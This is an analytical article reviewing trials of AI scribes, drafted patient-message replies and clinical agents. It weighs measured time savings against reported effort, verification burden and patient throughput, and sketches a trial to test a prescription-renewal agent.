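When AI drafts a note, the clinician has to read it, correct it and check for omissions. Spotting an omission still depends on remembering the visit, so a note is probably harder to check that evening than straight afterwards.

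The time a doctor saves with AI-drafted notes depends partly on how quickly she used to write them. If reading and correcting a draft takes three and a half minutes, a doctor who used to spend six minutes on a note saves two and a half, while one who spent three using a template loses half a minute. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026), a study of 310 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), found that those who had been slowest at documentation saved the most time.

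Clinicians also disagree about how finished the drafts are. In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, one physician reported saving 15 minutes a day, while another valued the tool but complained that it could not produce a note ready for "closure and billing".

AI scribes may also create extra reading for others. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a study in which documentation time fell modestly but notes grew longer. If a note is 150 words longer, each later reader needs nearly 40 seconds more to read it. Four readers, such as a specialist, a pharmacist and two nurses, would together use up the two and a half minutes that the doctor saved.

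### What the scribe trials found

Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) reported one of the first randomised trials of AI scribes in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025). They assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to a rival scribe, Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. The trial lasted two months. The physicians rated their workload on a four-item scale that resembles the longer NASA-TLX, with total scores from 0 to 400.

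NEJM AI also published a trial from the University of Wisconsin. Afshar and Baumann (2026) describe it in their slides, *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*. The trial had 66 participants: 48 physicians and 18 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. They received an AI scribe made by Abridge in three waves, in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Abridge supplied the software under an ordinary contract and did not fund the trial.

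In a Duke University trial, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026, *Comparing ambient scribes*) had 160 volunteers each use two scribes, half in one order and half in the other. This design can show which scribe is better, but it has no comparison group without a scribe.

The largest of these studies, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026), was not randomised. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic health systems, including 1,809 who received access to a scribe. It compared how each group's working time changed, which removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups. *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), a study in Singapore, used trained observers instead of computer logs to time nine clinicians in 169 consultations, with and without a scribe.

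The table gives the main results. A dash means that the measure was not among them.

| Study | Comparison | Time on notes | After-hours work | Task load and burnout | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lukac and colleagues, DAX (238 physicians in the whole trial) | Usual care | 1.7% less, not significant | — | Task load down 39.9 points out of 400; exhaustion down 0.32 on a 0–4 scale | Physicians noticed significant inaccuracies "occasionally" |
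| Lukac and colleagues, Nabla | Usual care | 9.5% less | — | Task load down 31.7 points and exhaustion down 0.23, both just short of significance | Same as DAX |
| Afshar and Baumann (66 clinicians) | Clinicians still waiting for the scribe | 20 minutes less per 8-hour day | 11 minutes less, not significant | Share with high exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4% | An AI judge scored accuracy at 4.44 out of 5 |
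| Chowdhury and colleagues (160 clinicians) | Another scribe | 3.2 minutes less per day with the better product | No meaningful difference between products | Burnout fell with both | — |
| Rotenstein and colleagues (8,581 clinicians) | Colleagues without access | 16 minutes less per 8 scheduled hours | 3 minutes less, not significant | Not measured | — |
| Tan and Heng (9 clinicians) | Same clinicians without a scribe | 4.5 minutes per consultation instead of 5.3 | — | — | — |

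The two scribes in the UCLA trial differed in their effect on time spent on notes, so a hospital cannot assume that any scribe will save as much time as one in a published study. Physicians in the trial used the scribes in only about a third of their visits. Nabla's 9.5% saving is an average over all visits, including the roughly 70% without the scribe. If the whole saving came from visits with the scribe, and those visits were otherwise typical, the notes for them took about a third less time.

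Rotenstein and colleagues also found larger savings among frequent users. Clinicians who used a scribe in at least half of their visits, about 32% of adopters, saved 27 minutes of documentation per 8 scheduled hours, compared with about 10 minutes for other adopters. But clinicians choose how often to use a scribe, and those who find it helpful will use it more. Requiring the others to use it twice as often might not save them as much time as the frequent users saved.

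Even a very good scribe can remove only part of the work in the record system. Before they had scribes, the adopters in that study spent about 7.4 hours in the record system for every 8 hours of scheduled patient care, and only 2.7 of those hours went to notes. The 16 minutes saved were 10% of the time spent on notes, and total time in the record system fell by 13 minutes, or 3%. The researchers suggest that clinicians spent some of the difference checking notes, answering messages or reading test results.

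The evidence on errors is weaker than the evidence on time. Physicians at UCLA gave their impressions, but they could not report mistakes they had overlooked, and earlier experiments suggest there could be many of these. In Wisconsin, a language model scored 7,966 notes and gave them 4.57 out of 5 for thoroughness. That score is weak evidence that the notes were complete, because AI checkers in Fox's tests were very bad at noticing what a note had left out.

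### Evenings and days off

Doctors often finish their notes at home, which the literature calls "pajama time". In the controlled studies, AI scribes reduced this time little or not at all on average.

The Wisconsin trial's apparent reduction in after-hours work was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded the highest 3% of observations. They had found that their method of converting the logs to a standard 8-hour day produced some extreme values. The reduction in note time remained after a similar check. In interviews with ten of the participants, clinicians described after-hours work as "rare" since starting to use the scribe. The logs do not support such a large change for the whole group, although the ten may have been among those who benefited most.

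Larger figures come from studies with weaker designs or from selected groups. HealthDay's *Ambient artificial intelligence scribe linked to reduction in burnout* describes a before-and-after study in which participants reported 0.90 hours less after-hours documentation. *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) reports a reduction of "up to 16.6%" at that US hospital system. "Up to" describes the best result, so the average could be much smaller.

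Some clinicians can benefit even when the average change is close to zero. In the five-site study, after-hours work fell by about 20 minutes per 8 scheduled hours among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and by 6 minutes among women, but did not change among attending physicians. At Jefferson, nurse practitioners and physician assistants gained 2.5 times as much time per day as physicians. Neither result establishes why, but nurse practitioners and physician assistants may have had more notes of the kind that scribes write well.

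After-hours work fell much more when someone other than the doctor corrected the drafts. Mass General Brigham's *Hybrid ambient documentation reduces after hours work* describes a programme that combined AI with a remote human scribe. After 50 days, after-hours work was down 41% and delayed notes were down 66%. This suggests that checking and finishing drafts accounts for much of doctors' after-hours work. The programme moved that work to the scribe, whom the hospital has to pay.

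### Why work can feel easier without being shorter

In the UCLA scribe trial, Nabla users saved measurable time and DAX users did not, yet DAX users reported a larger drop in task load. The difference between the two drops is too small to mean much, but changes in reported effort did not match changes in time.

A plausible explanation is that a doctor who types throughout a visit has to listen, think, remember and write at once, but can give most of her attention to the patient if the scribe keeps the record. In Singapore, clinicians made eye contact for 77.1% of the consultation with the scribe and 69.6% without it, while the total time per patient hardly changed. Reading a draft may also be less tiring than spending the same time trying to remember what the patient said.

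Most of the task load scale does not concern time. If a doctor lowers her ratings from 70 to 55 for mental demand, 65 to 50 for effort, 80 to 75 for time pressure and 15 to 10 for physical demand, her total falls by 40 points, even if she finishes work at the same time. That is about as much as the average drop with DAX.

Doctors may mistake this relief for a time saving. In the UCSF study, 86.5% of surveyed physicians thought the scribe had reduced their documentation time, but their answers were not significantly related to the change in their logged time. The predicted chance of reporting a significant reduction was 31% for a physician whose documentation time had not changed and only 42.5% for one who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most clinicians believed they were saving hours each week outside clinic time, while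 logs showed that frequent users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day on notes.

The same gap between perceived and measured time savings appeared in a hospital ward. Stanford researchers built what Stanford (2026) calls an agent to write discharge summaries, which take a doctor 15 to 30 minutes each. It only drafted the text, which physicians could use, edit or ignore. Nearly a third of the clinicians estimated that they saved more than 15 minutes per summary, but the measured average saving was 2.9 minutes and not statistically significant, according to TechTarget. The researchers concluded that the main benefit was "cognitive offloading". Most of the ten physicians who answered the survey may have felt that relief, but three reported a higher cognitive load than before.

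Expectations could also explain part of the drop in reported effort. The best evidence is a 2026 UCLA trial of another drafting tool, Epic's patient chart summaries. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports that 284 outpatient clinicians took part for 90 days. Those with the tool rated their task load 27.4 points lower on the 400-point scale, and their burnout scores also fell. Yet they interacted with only 14.2% of the summaries and saved 1.2 seconds per charting encounter. More than half of the users were concerned about inaccurate information or the tool's limitations.

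The drop in task load was therefore at least two thirds as large as with the scribes, even though clinicians mostly ignored the summary tool. Some clinicians may have read the summaries without clicking on them, and summarizing one very long chart could reduce task load more than summarizing ten short ones. But so little use is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Some of it probably came from clinicians knowing they had received a new tool, and the same may be true of some of the effect in the scribe trials.

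A less welcome explanation is that some doctors stop checking carefully. The UCSF researchers expect editing time to fall as the software improves and physicians come to trust it, but the logs would show the same drop if doctors were only checking less carefully.

### Volunteers, short trials and ratings that cannot be blinded

Nearly all of these clinicians chose to use a scribe. The Wisconsin trial enrolled only people willing to use one, and the UCSF study covered 18.7% of the eligible physicians. Randomisation makes the comparison within a trial fair, but it doesn't show what would happen if a hospital gave the scribe to everyone, including doctors who write quickly or dislike being recorded.

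Self-selection causes a bigger problem in studies with no comparison group. A doctor is more likely to sign up for an AI scribe during a bad month, and the next month would probably be better even if the scribe did nothing. This could contribute to the large improvements in before-and-after surveys. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that the share of participants with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. UCSF DoC-IT's *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* reports a drop from 51% to 29% at two health systems. The pilot that measured a saving of 13.6 minutes a day found no significant change in burnout.

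Comparison groups also matter when measuring time spent on notes. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* cites a study of 3,442 physicians in which note time fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit among scribe users and from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes among non-users. The scribe could therefore account for about 12 seconds of the users' 30-second saving, rather than the full 30 seconds that data on users alone would suggest.

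Doctors in a trial of AI scribes know whether software is writing their notes. Those who were looking forward to the scribe may rate their work generously once they have it, while those in the control group may feel worse about typing because they know that others no longer have to. Logs of time spent avoid this problem, which is one reason to give more weight to the modest time savings than to the large changes in reported mood.

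Most of the studies were also short. Lukac's trial ran for two months, and Rotenstein's estimates are most reliable for the first five months after adoption. Use can fall quickly. In the chart summary trial, clinicians interacted with 21.5% of the summaries in the first month and 10.5% in the third. The Wisconsin researchers found no sign that the scribe's effect on well-being changed during their trial, but they warned that the supplier can update a scribe without notice, so the software in week 15 may not behave as it did in week 2.

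*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, pooled results on burnout. The 95% prediction intervals, which estimate the range of effects a new study might find, included the possibility of no effect. A hospital that installs an AI scribe can therefore reasonably hope that burnout will fall, but it should not promise clinicians that it will.

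### Drafted replies to patients

Patients' messages are another source of evening work, and Epic's record system can draft replies to them. In a study published in 2024, Garcia and colleagues followed 162 clinicians at Stanford who had access to these drafts for five weeks. The clinicians used a draft for about 20% of messages on average. Their reading, writing and reply times did not change, but their task load score fell by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, and they reported less exhaustion.

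Tai-Seale and colleagues compared 52 physicians at the University of California, San Diego, who had AI-written drafts of replies to patient messages with 70 who did not. The drafts were associated with 21.8% more time spent reading and 17.9% longer replies. Physicians who had drafts did not reply any faster.

Drafts did not speed up replies in either the Stanford or the San Diego study, though people sometimes cite the first as good news and the second as bad. Garcia's finding of lower burden came from comparing the same clinicians before and after they started using drafts, with no control group, so it may share the weaknesses of the scribe surveys. Physicians in San Diego presumably spent more time reading because they had to read the draft as well as the patient's message.

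Whether drafts save time depends largely on how many of them clinicians use. If a clinician spends *r* seconds reading each draft, uses a share *u* of them, and saves *s* seconds of writing each time she uses one, then:

average time saved per message = *u* × *s* − *r*

If a doctor spends 10 seconds reading each draft and uses 20% of them, each used draft must save 50 seconds of writing to break even. If each saves only 40 seconds, a doctor who answers 50 messages a day loses 100 seconds a day. If she used 50% of the drafts, she would save more than eight minutes. A hospital could save more time by showing drafts only for the kinds of message where clinicians usually accept them, such as questions about appointments.

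Researchers have since paid much attention to the quality of the drafts. Fox's *GenAI-enabled EHRs match human clinicians in messaging, new study shows* reports that at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, drafts that could use the patient's own data were about as accurate, complete and empathetic as clinicians' replies. The drafts were also longer and more complex, so they take longer to check, and patients who have difficulty reading may not understand them. A confused patient may well write back, giving the clinician another message to answer.

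In Biro's experiment, doctors found the drafts helpful but missed most of the errors in them. In live pilots, doctors used few of the drafts they were offered. Hospitals have to worry that doctors may not check drafts that are good enough to use, while weaker drafts just give doctors more to read.

### Who gets the saved time?

A clinic can let doctors keep the time scribes save them, or it can book more patients. Rotenstein and colleagues found that scribe adoption was associated with about half an extra visit per clinician per week, an increase of 1.7%, relative to non-adopters. Weekly visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 among adopters and from 26.3 to 24.5 among the others, so scribes seem to have made the decline smaller.

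Suppose a clinician has 24 scheduled hours a week, and each visit takes half an hour including the paperwork. At the average rate, she would spend about 40 minutes less a week in the record system and use 15 of those minutes for an additional half visit. That would leave her about 25 minutes for other work, her patients or herself. None of the five health systems required adopters to see more patients, however, so these figures can't be used to predict what would happen at a hospital that did.

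Nurse practitioners and physician assistants with a scribe delivered about two more visits a week, while the increase for attending physicians was small and not statistically significant. Residents saved the most time, about 94 minutes of documentation per 8 scheduled hours, but that estimate is based on only 37 adopters. This large saving is not clearly a benefit, because residents also have the most to lose from missing practice in writing notes.

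The financial gain was modest. Using Medicare's payment rates, the researchers estimated $167 in additional visit revenue per clinician per month, before subtracting the cost of the scribe. Each clinician had about two extra visits a month, which could account for most of that revenue at roughly $80 per visit. But better documentation can also support a higher billing code for the same visit, and the researchers could not tell how much of the revenue came from that.

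In Wisconsin, diagnosis codes matched the documentation more closely when clinicians used the scribe. In a sample of 6,110 notes, the match scored 6.87 out of 10 by professional coders' standards with the scribe, and 5.94 when clinicians wrote the notes themselves. More accurate codes are useful in themselves, but they can also increase what insurers and patients pay, even if the doctor spends no more time with patients.

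The cost of the software gives managers a reason to want more visits. If a scribe cost $250 a month, a hospital with the average revenue gain would lose $83 per clinician, which about one more visit a month would cover. But a manager who has heard from doctors that they save hours every week may ask for many more visits than that. The UCSF researchers warn that adding patients could cancel the improvement in well-being, because the doctors who feel relief are often not the ones who save time. The Stanford researchers gave a similar warning about discharge summaries, according to epocrates.

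Mass General Brigham's hybrid programme shows that much of the benefit can go into extra billed work. Its clinicians billed for 12% more work, measured in the units that US health care uses to set doctors' fees, while their after-hours work fell. They apparently gained in both respects, but they had a human scribe to finish their notes.

As Wisconsin's hospital system expanded its AI scribe to 556 clinicians, the number with a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35, which cut costs by $4.4 million. This saving did not depend on doctors seeing more patients. However, the change may have meant more work for doctors who used to have a human scribe, since they now have to correct the drafts themselves.

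## Clinician workload when agents carry out whole tasks

A scribe gives the doctor a draft to check. An agent that carries out a whole task also gives her the cases it could not finish, and somebody has to set it up and keep it running. The time it saves on an average case is therefore:

net time saved = usual time − (setup + review + correction + escalation rate × time per escalation)

In a hypothetical clinic, a doctor takes an average of 4 minutes to renew a lisinopril prescription. Staff spend 30 hours setting up and testing an agent that handles 10,000 renewals before its next major update, so setup adds about 11 seconds to each. The doctor spends 60 seconds reviewing each renewal and an average of 15 seconds correcting it. The agent escalates 11.5% of cases, and each of these takes her another 6 minutes, which adds an average of 41 seconds per renewal. The clinic saves 240 − (11 + 60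 + 15 + 41) = 113 seconds per renewal.

Doctronic's agent escalated 28% of cases in Utah. At that rate, the same clinic would lose 14 seconds per renewal if each escalation took 10 minutes.

The usual time has to be an average that includes difficult cases. If a clinic compared the time spent on the agent's escalations with the time a routine renewal takes, it would blame the agent for cases that were always slow.

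The calculation also has to include everyone who does part of the work. If a nurse takes over the escalations, the doctor's time falls and the nurse's rises. El Arab and colleagues want researchers to measure the complete episode, from the start of a task until someone has confirmed that it is finished, including repeated questions to patients, corrections to the record and monitoring the agent. None of the studies in their nursing review showed that an agent had reduced nurses' work by this measure.

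### Why effort needs its own measurement

Imagine that a doctor has 34 routine renewals, which take 2 minutes each, and six difficult ones, which take 10 minutes each. The session lasts 128 minutes. If an agent takes over the routine cases, she finishes in an hour, but she spends the whole hour on difficult decisions. If she rates the mental demand of routine cases at 20 out of 100 and difficult ones at 80, the time-weighted average for the session rises from 48 to 80.

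She may still prefer the shorter session. But if the clinic fills the time saved with her colleagues' difficult cases, she will work as long as before without any easy cases in between. A time log would show no change, although she might be much more tired.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in industry in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation tends to take over the easy parts of a job and leave people with the hard parts and the monitoring, which people do badly over long periods. The review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* applies her argument to medicine but could not test it, because none of its 21 studies used a validated instrument to measure the burden of verification. Its five categories of AI tool also did not include agents. The g-AMIE study did ask reviewers about effort, but it had no baseline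 for comparison.

### An agent that phones heart patients

Annapoorna Kini and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York studied the pre-procedure phone agent from El Arab's review. The patients were about to have a cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor guides a thin tube through a blood vessel to the heart. A nurse used to phone each patient the day before to explain when to arrive and when to stop eating, and to ask about medicines, allergies and other risks.

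*Voice AI Supports Pre-Procedural Cardiac Calls* describes an agent that calls patients before cardiac procedures, redials if nobody answers, and refers questions about medicines to a nurse. A nurse then checks every call, phones the patient if something is unclear, and signs the report before it enters the record.

The agent made 1,606 calls to 1,431 patients over six months. In the last three months, after the team stopped adjusting the software, 42.6% of calls needed no further contact from a nurse. About a third needed a callback. In most of the others, the patient did not finish the call or the agent handed it to staff.

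Nurses spent an estimated 8.9 minutes per patient with the agent, compared with 20 minutes before, a saving of 11.1 minutes. The article gives the yearly saving as 37.3 twelve-hour nursing shifts, or about 448 hours, which is roughly a fifth of a full-time job. At about 3,200 calls a year, that is a saving of only 8.4 minutes per patient, probably because the calculation counts only the calls that patients completed by themselves or with a callback, about three quarters of the total.

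The 20-minute figure is the weaker of the two estimates because it is what nurses reported for usual care, and the study had no comparison group of similar patients phoned by nurses over the same period. Such estimates can be far off, as clinicians' guesses were in Stanford's study of discharge summaries. The nurses may also have been thinking of patients who needed an interpreter, while the study included only English speakers who could manage the call alone.

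The 8.9-minute average comes from the signing times mentioned earlier, excluding gaps of 40 minutes or more. If one report in 20 had taken 45 minutes, the true average would be 10.7 minutes. The table shows how many minutes the agent would save per patient under different assumptions.

| True time for usual care | Agent arrangement takes 8.9 minutes | Agent arrangement takes 10.7 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
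| 20 minutes | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| 15 minutes | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| 10 minutes | 1.1 | −0.7 |

The gaps left out of the estimate matter less than the guess about usual care. Nearly a third of the reports would each have to take 45 minutes to cancel out an 11-minute saving, and some of the gaps were surely lunch breaks. The estimate also includes shorter breaks, which make the agent look slower than it was. The agent probably does save time, because nurses no longer make most of the calls, but nobody can say how much. Timing a few dozen ordinary calls before the launch would have removed much of the doubt.

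The estimate leaves out setup time too. In the first three months, the team simplified the identity check, added text messages to warn patients of the call, and updated the language model. The weekly share of calls that patients completed rose from 58.3% to 92%. The hospital also had to review the system's security and legal risks and train each nurse individually. If all this work took 500 hours, the hospital would need more than a year to save that much time, even at the published rate.

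The nurses' review caught errors. In the first phase, the agent gave six unsupported or incorrect answers that led to incomplete calls, including a wrong callback number and wrong information about an overnight stay, and nurses corrected the information. A hospital that dropped the review to save more time would need another way to catch such mistakes.

In Becker's Hospital Review's *Meet Sofiya, Mount Sinai’s latest AI assistant*, Kini said that nurses were needed at the bedside, not for repetitive clerical work. That would be a good use of the time, but the 37.3 shifts were calculated from minutes per patient, not from recorded hours at the bedside. The published results also include no measure of the nurses' effort. Their work may have become harder in one respect, because they now phone mainly the patients whose answers were unclear.

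### An interview before the specialist's appointment

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide much better evidence about time in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*. They tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients, suggests diagnoses and tests, and writes a referral report. PreA carries out a whole task that a clinician would otherwise do, although El Arab's review did not count it as an agent.

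The trial took place at two teaching hospitals in western China. The researchers randomised 2,138 patients to use PreA alone, use it with an assistant's help, or go straight to the specialist. They analysed data from 2,069 of these patients. The 111 specialists read the report on the patient's phone just before the consultation. For patients who had not used PreA, the report gave only age and sex.

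The table compares patients who used PreA alone with those who did not use it. The reading time with PreA is an average that also includes patients who had help.

| Average minutes per patient | With PreA | Without PreA | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient's time with PreA | 3.51 | 0 | +3.51 |
| Doctor's time reading the report | 0.25 | 0.07 | +0.18 |
| Consultation | 3.14 | 4.41 | −1.27 |
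| Doctor's total | 3.39 | 4.48 | −1.09 |
| Patient's total | 6.65 | 4.41 | +2.24 |

Consultations were 28.7% shorter with PreA, but the doctor's time saving falls to about 24% once reading time is included. This result is more reliable than the Mount Sinai estimate because the comparison was randomised and the durations come from PreA and hospital records.

Patients, however, spent about 50% longer answering questions. This may not have lengthened their visits, because the researchers recruited them in waiting rooms where the average wait was more than half an hour. In a clinic without queues, the same interview would lengthen the visit. The researchers did not report the total time from arrival to departure, or how long doctors spent on test results and return visits, so the trial cannot show that the whole episode of care became shorter.

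Doctors spent only 15 seconds on the PreA report, enough to read about 60 words. They then questioned the patient themselves, whereas the g-AMIE reviewers could check only by reading. A PreA report can therefore save time without the doctor having to verify all of it, though 15 seconds would be a poor check if the doctor had to sign the report after only reading it.

The assistants made no clear difference to the length of consultations, which averaged 3.17 minutes when patients had help and 3.14 when they did not. Tao and colleagues conclude that PreA can operate without staff, but El Arab and colleagues object that the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the two arrangements are equivalent. The objection matters little for time, because the published averages imply that an assistant would lengthen or shorten a consultation by about 18 seconds at most. Each patient spent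 about three and a half minutes with PreA, so helping all of them would probably take more staff time than it saved.

Doctors who took part in the trial also saw more patients per shift than similar colleagues who did not (28.5 compared with 24.8). This suggests that they used the time PreA saved to see more patients, but the comparison was not randomised, and PreA can hardly explain the whole difference. About 1,380 patients used PreA, or 12 per doctor. Even if each doctor saw all 12 in one shift, PreA would have saved about 14 minutes, enough for three more patients at the usual pace, and it would have saved less per shift if the 12 were spread over several. The participating doctors may simply have worked faster.

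A doctor who sees more patients in the same shift may not feel relief. Only 54.1% of the specialists thought PreA reduced their workload, although the average consultation was more than a minute shorter. The trial did not use a workload scale such as NASA-TLX, so it cannot show whether the shorter consultations were easier or just more hurried.

A smaller study, *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Pre-CT Informed Consent*, found a similar effect on time. Patients who had first used a chatbot talked with a doctor before their CT scan for a median of 120 seconds, compared with 195 seconds for the others. Interviewing and informing patients may suit this kind of software because the patient does part of the work and the doctor would have talked to them anyway.

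### Other evidence on clinicians' effort

OrthoPilot is closer to a full agent. It works out which facts are missing about a hospital patient with a bone, joint or muscle disorder, finds them in the hospital's systems and recommends what to do at each stage of care. *Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-month randomised trial with 8,240 inpatients at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai. The paper reports that OrthoPilot reduced the workload of physicians and nurses, and that the hospital treated 9.7% more cases per bed.

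The second result complicates the first, because if a ward treats 9.7% more patients with the same staff, the work per patient has to fall by more than 8.8% before the staff have less to do in total. Shorter stays may also remove the easiest days, when a patient is nearly well and needs little care. Nurses would then be caring for sicker patients on average, even if each patient needed less of their time over the whole stay.

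Studies without a comparison group can report much larger time savings. *From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms*, a 2026 paper, describes a hospital platform that combines drafting tools with agents that check the drafts against policy and billing rules. It reports that documentation time fell by 4.2 hours per clinician per week, or 31%, and that the platform saved 56 minutes on each discharge summary. Doctors at Stanford needed less time than that to write a whole summary, so summaries at this hospital must have taken much longer before the platform was introduced. The figures also compare staff with their own earlier work over as much as 18 months, during which staffing and patients may have changed.

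Workload questionnaires have the same weakness when nobody fills them in before the change. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), 100 users of Scout, a tool that searches and summarises patients' records, gave it low NASA-TLX scores of 20 out of 100 for mental demand and 36 for effort. The scores suggest that Scout is easy to use, but they do not show how hard the same search was without it. Users also reported saving 5 to 15 minutes per patient, but the researchers did not check this against logs.

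*Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* compared workload scores before and after staff began using AI to prepare patients' charts. Mental demand and time pressure did not change significantly, but only eight people answered the follow-up survey, so the study could have missed a moderate improvement. Their comments support the idea that work had moved from writing to checking. One said that "proofing" the AI's text was an extra step, and preparation took about as long as before or slightly less.

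Research on administrative software often measures the process instead of staff workload. *Integrating Prior Authorization Into Clinical Workflows for Care Access and Practitioner Experience* (Chen, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) reports on software for prior authorisation in 6,551 radiotherapy cases. The refusal rate fell by an average of 65%, the median time to authorisation fell by 34%, and staff were more satisfied. Fewer refusals should mean fewer appeals to write, but an insurer can answer sooner without saving the clinic any work. To measure workload, a hospital also has to record how long its staff spend on each request.

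### What German clinicians expect

Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026 for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* (2026). Many hoped agents would take over documentation, scheduling and referrals, leaving more time for patients. One physician thought losing the routine work could make the job more meaningful.

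They also expected new work. "The work doesn’t really go away. It just shifts," one nurse said. This "second-order workload," as the researchers call it, consists of monitoring the agent, checking and correcting its work, and stepping in on cases it cannot handle. Several participants worried that watching several automated processes at once would break up their attention.

One nurse expected to be "never fully ‘done’ anymore", because the agent would still be running after her shift and she might wonder whether it needed her. Neither a time log nor a questionnaire about a single task would measure that worry. The burden would also be new because, unlike a half-written note, an agent might send a message or change an appointment overnight.

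Participants expected to remain responsible for actions the system carried out. A physician said they would still have to face the patient if the system made a wrong decision. Nurses said patients would come to them with a problem no matter who had caused it. This responsibility could make supervision more tiring than the same amount of reading, because clinicians would be answering for actions they had not chosen and might not have seen.

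These are mostly expectations, because although some participants had used simpler AI tools, agents were not part of routine work in most of their workplaces. The interviewers began by explaining what an agent was, which may have shaped the answers, but the participants themselves raised the need for checking and exception handling. People who volunteer for such interviews may also have stronger hopes or fears than their colleagues. The study by Mache and colleagues is a good guide to what researchers should measure, but it did not measure workload or stress, so it cannot show how large the effects will be.

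### A trial that could settle the question

The best way to test a renewal agent would be to randomise whole clinics. If each doctor used the agent for only half of her patients, she might change how she handled the others, and work could move to colleagues without anyone noticing.

One group of clinics would use the agent, a second would use a simpler tool that only fills in the renewal form, and a third would carry on as usual. The second group matters because people may report less effort simply from having a new tool, as some probably did in the UCLA trial of chart summaries. If both tools used the same model and records, as El Arab and colleagues recommend, the comparison would also show whether letting the software act saves more work than letting it draft.

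Half of the clinics in each group would keep the number of patients per doctor fixed, and the other half could book more. Without this split, researchers could not distinguish an agent that saved no time from one whose saved time was filled with extra appointments.

The main outcome would be total staff time per completed renewal, including nurses', receptionists' and pharmacists' time. Logs would supply most of this data, and observers would time a sample of shifts to catch phone calls and conversations. Clinicians would fill in the NASA-TLX after randomly chosen sessions and report that evening whether they were still thinking about the agent's work. To test whether doctors were still checking, researchers would insert errors into the queue that were blocked from taking effect. The trial should last at least a year and count setup time from the first day.

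It would not have to be enormous. If staff time per renewal varied with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, then to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 minute between two groups, each group would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4² / 1² ≈ 251 renewals.

Clustering within clinics raises this number. With 100 renewals per clinic and a within-clinic correlation (ρ) of 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, so each group would need about 1,500 renewals from 15 clinics.

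Testing safety would require a much larger trial. Detecting a doubling in the rate of harmful renewals, from 0.1% to 0.2%, would take about 23,500 renewals in each group, even before allowing for clustering. A trial could show that an agent saves a minute per renewal and still be far too small to show whether it harms more patients. If a clinic then wanted to save more time by reviewing fewer cases, El Arab and colleagues would want a separate study, with safety limits and stopping rules agreed in advance.
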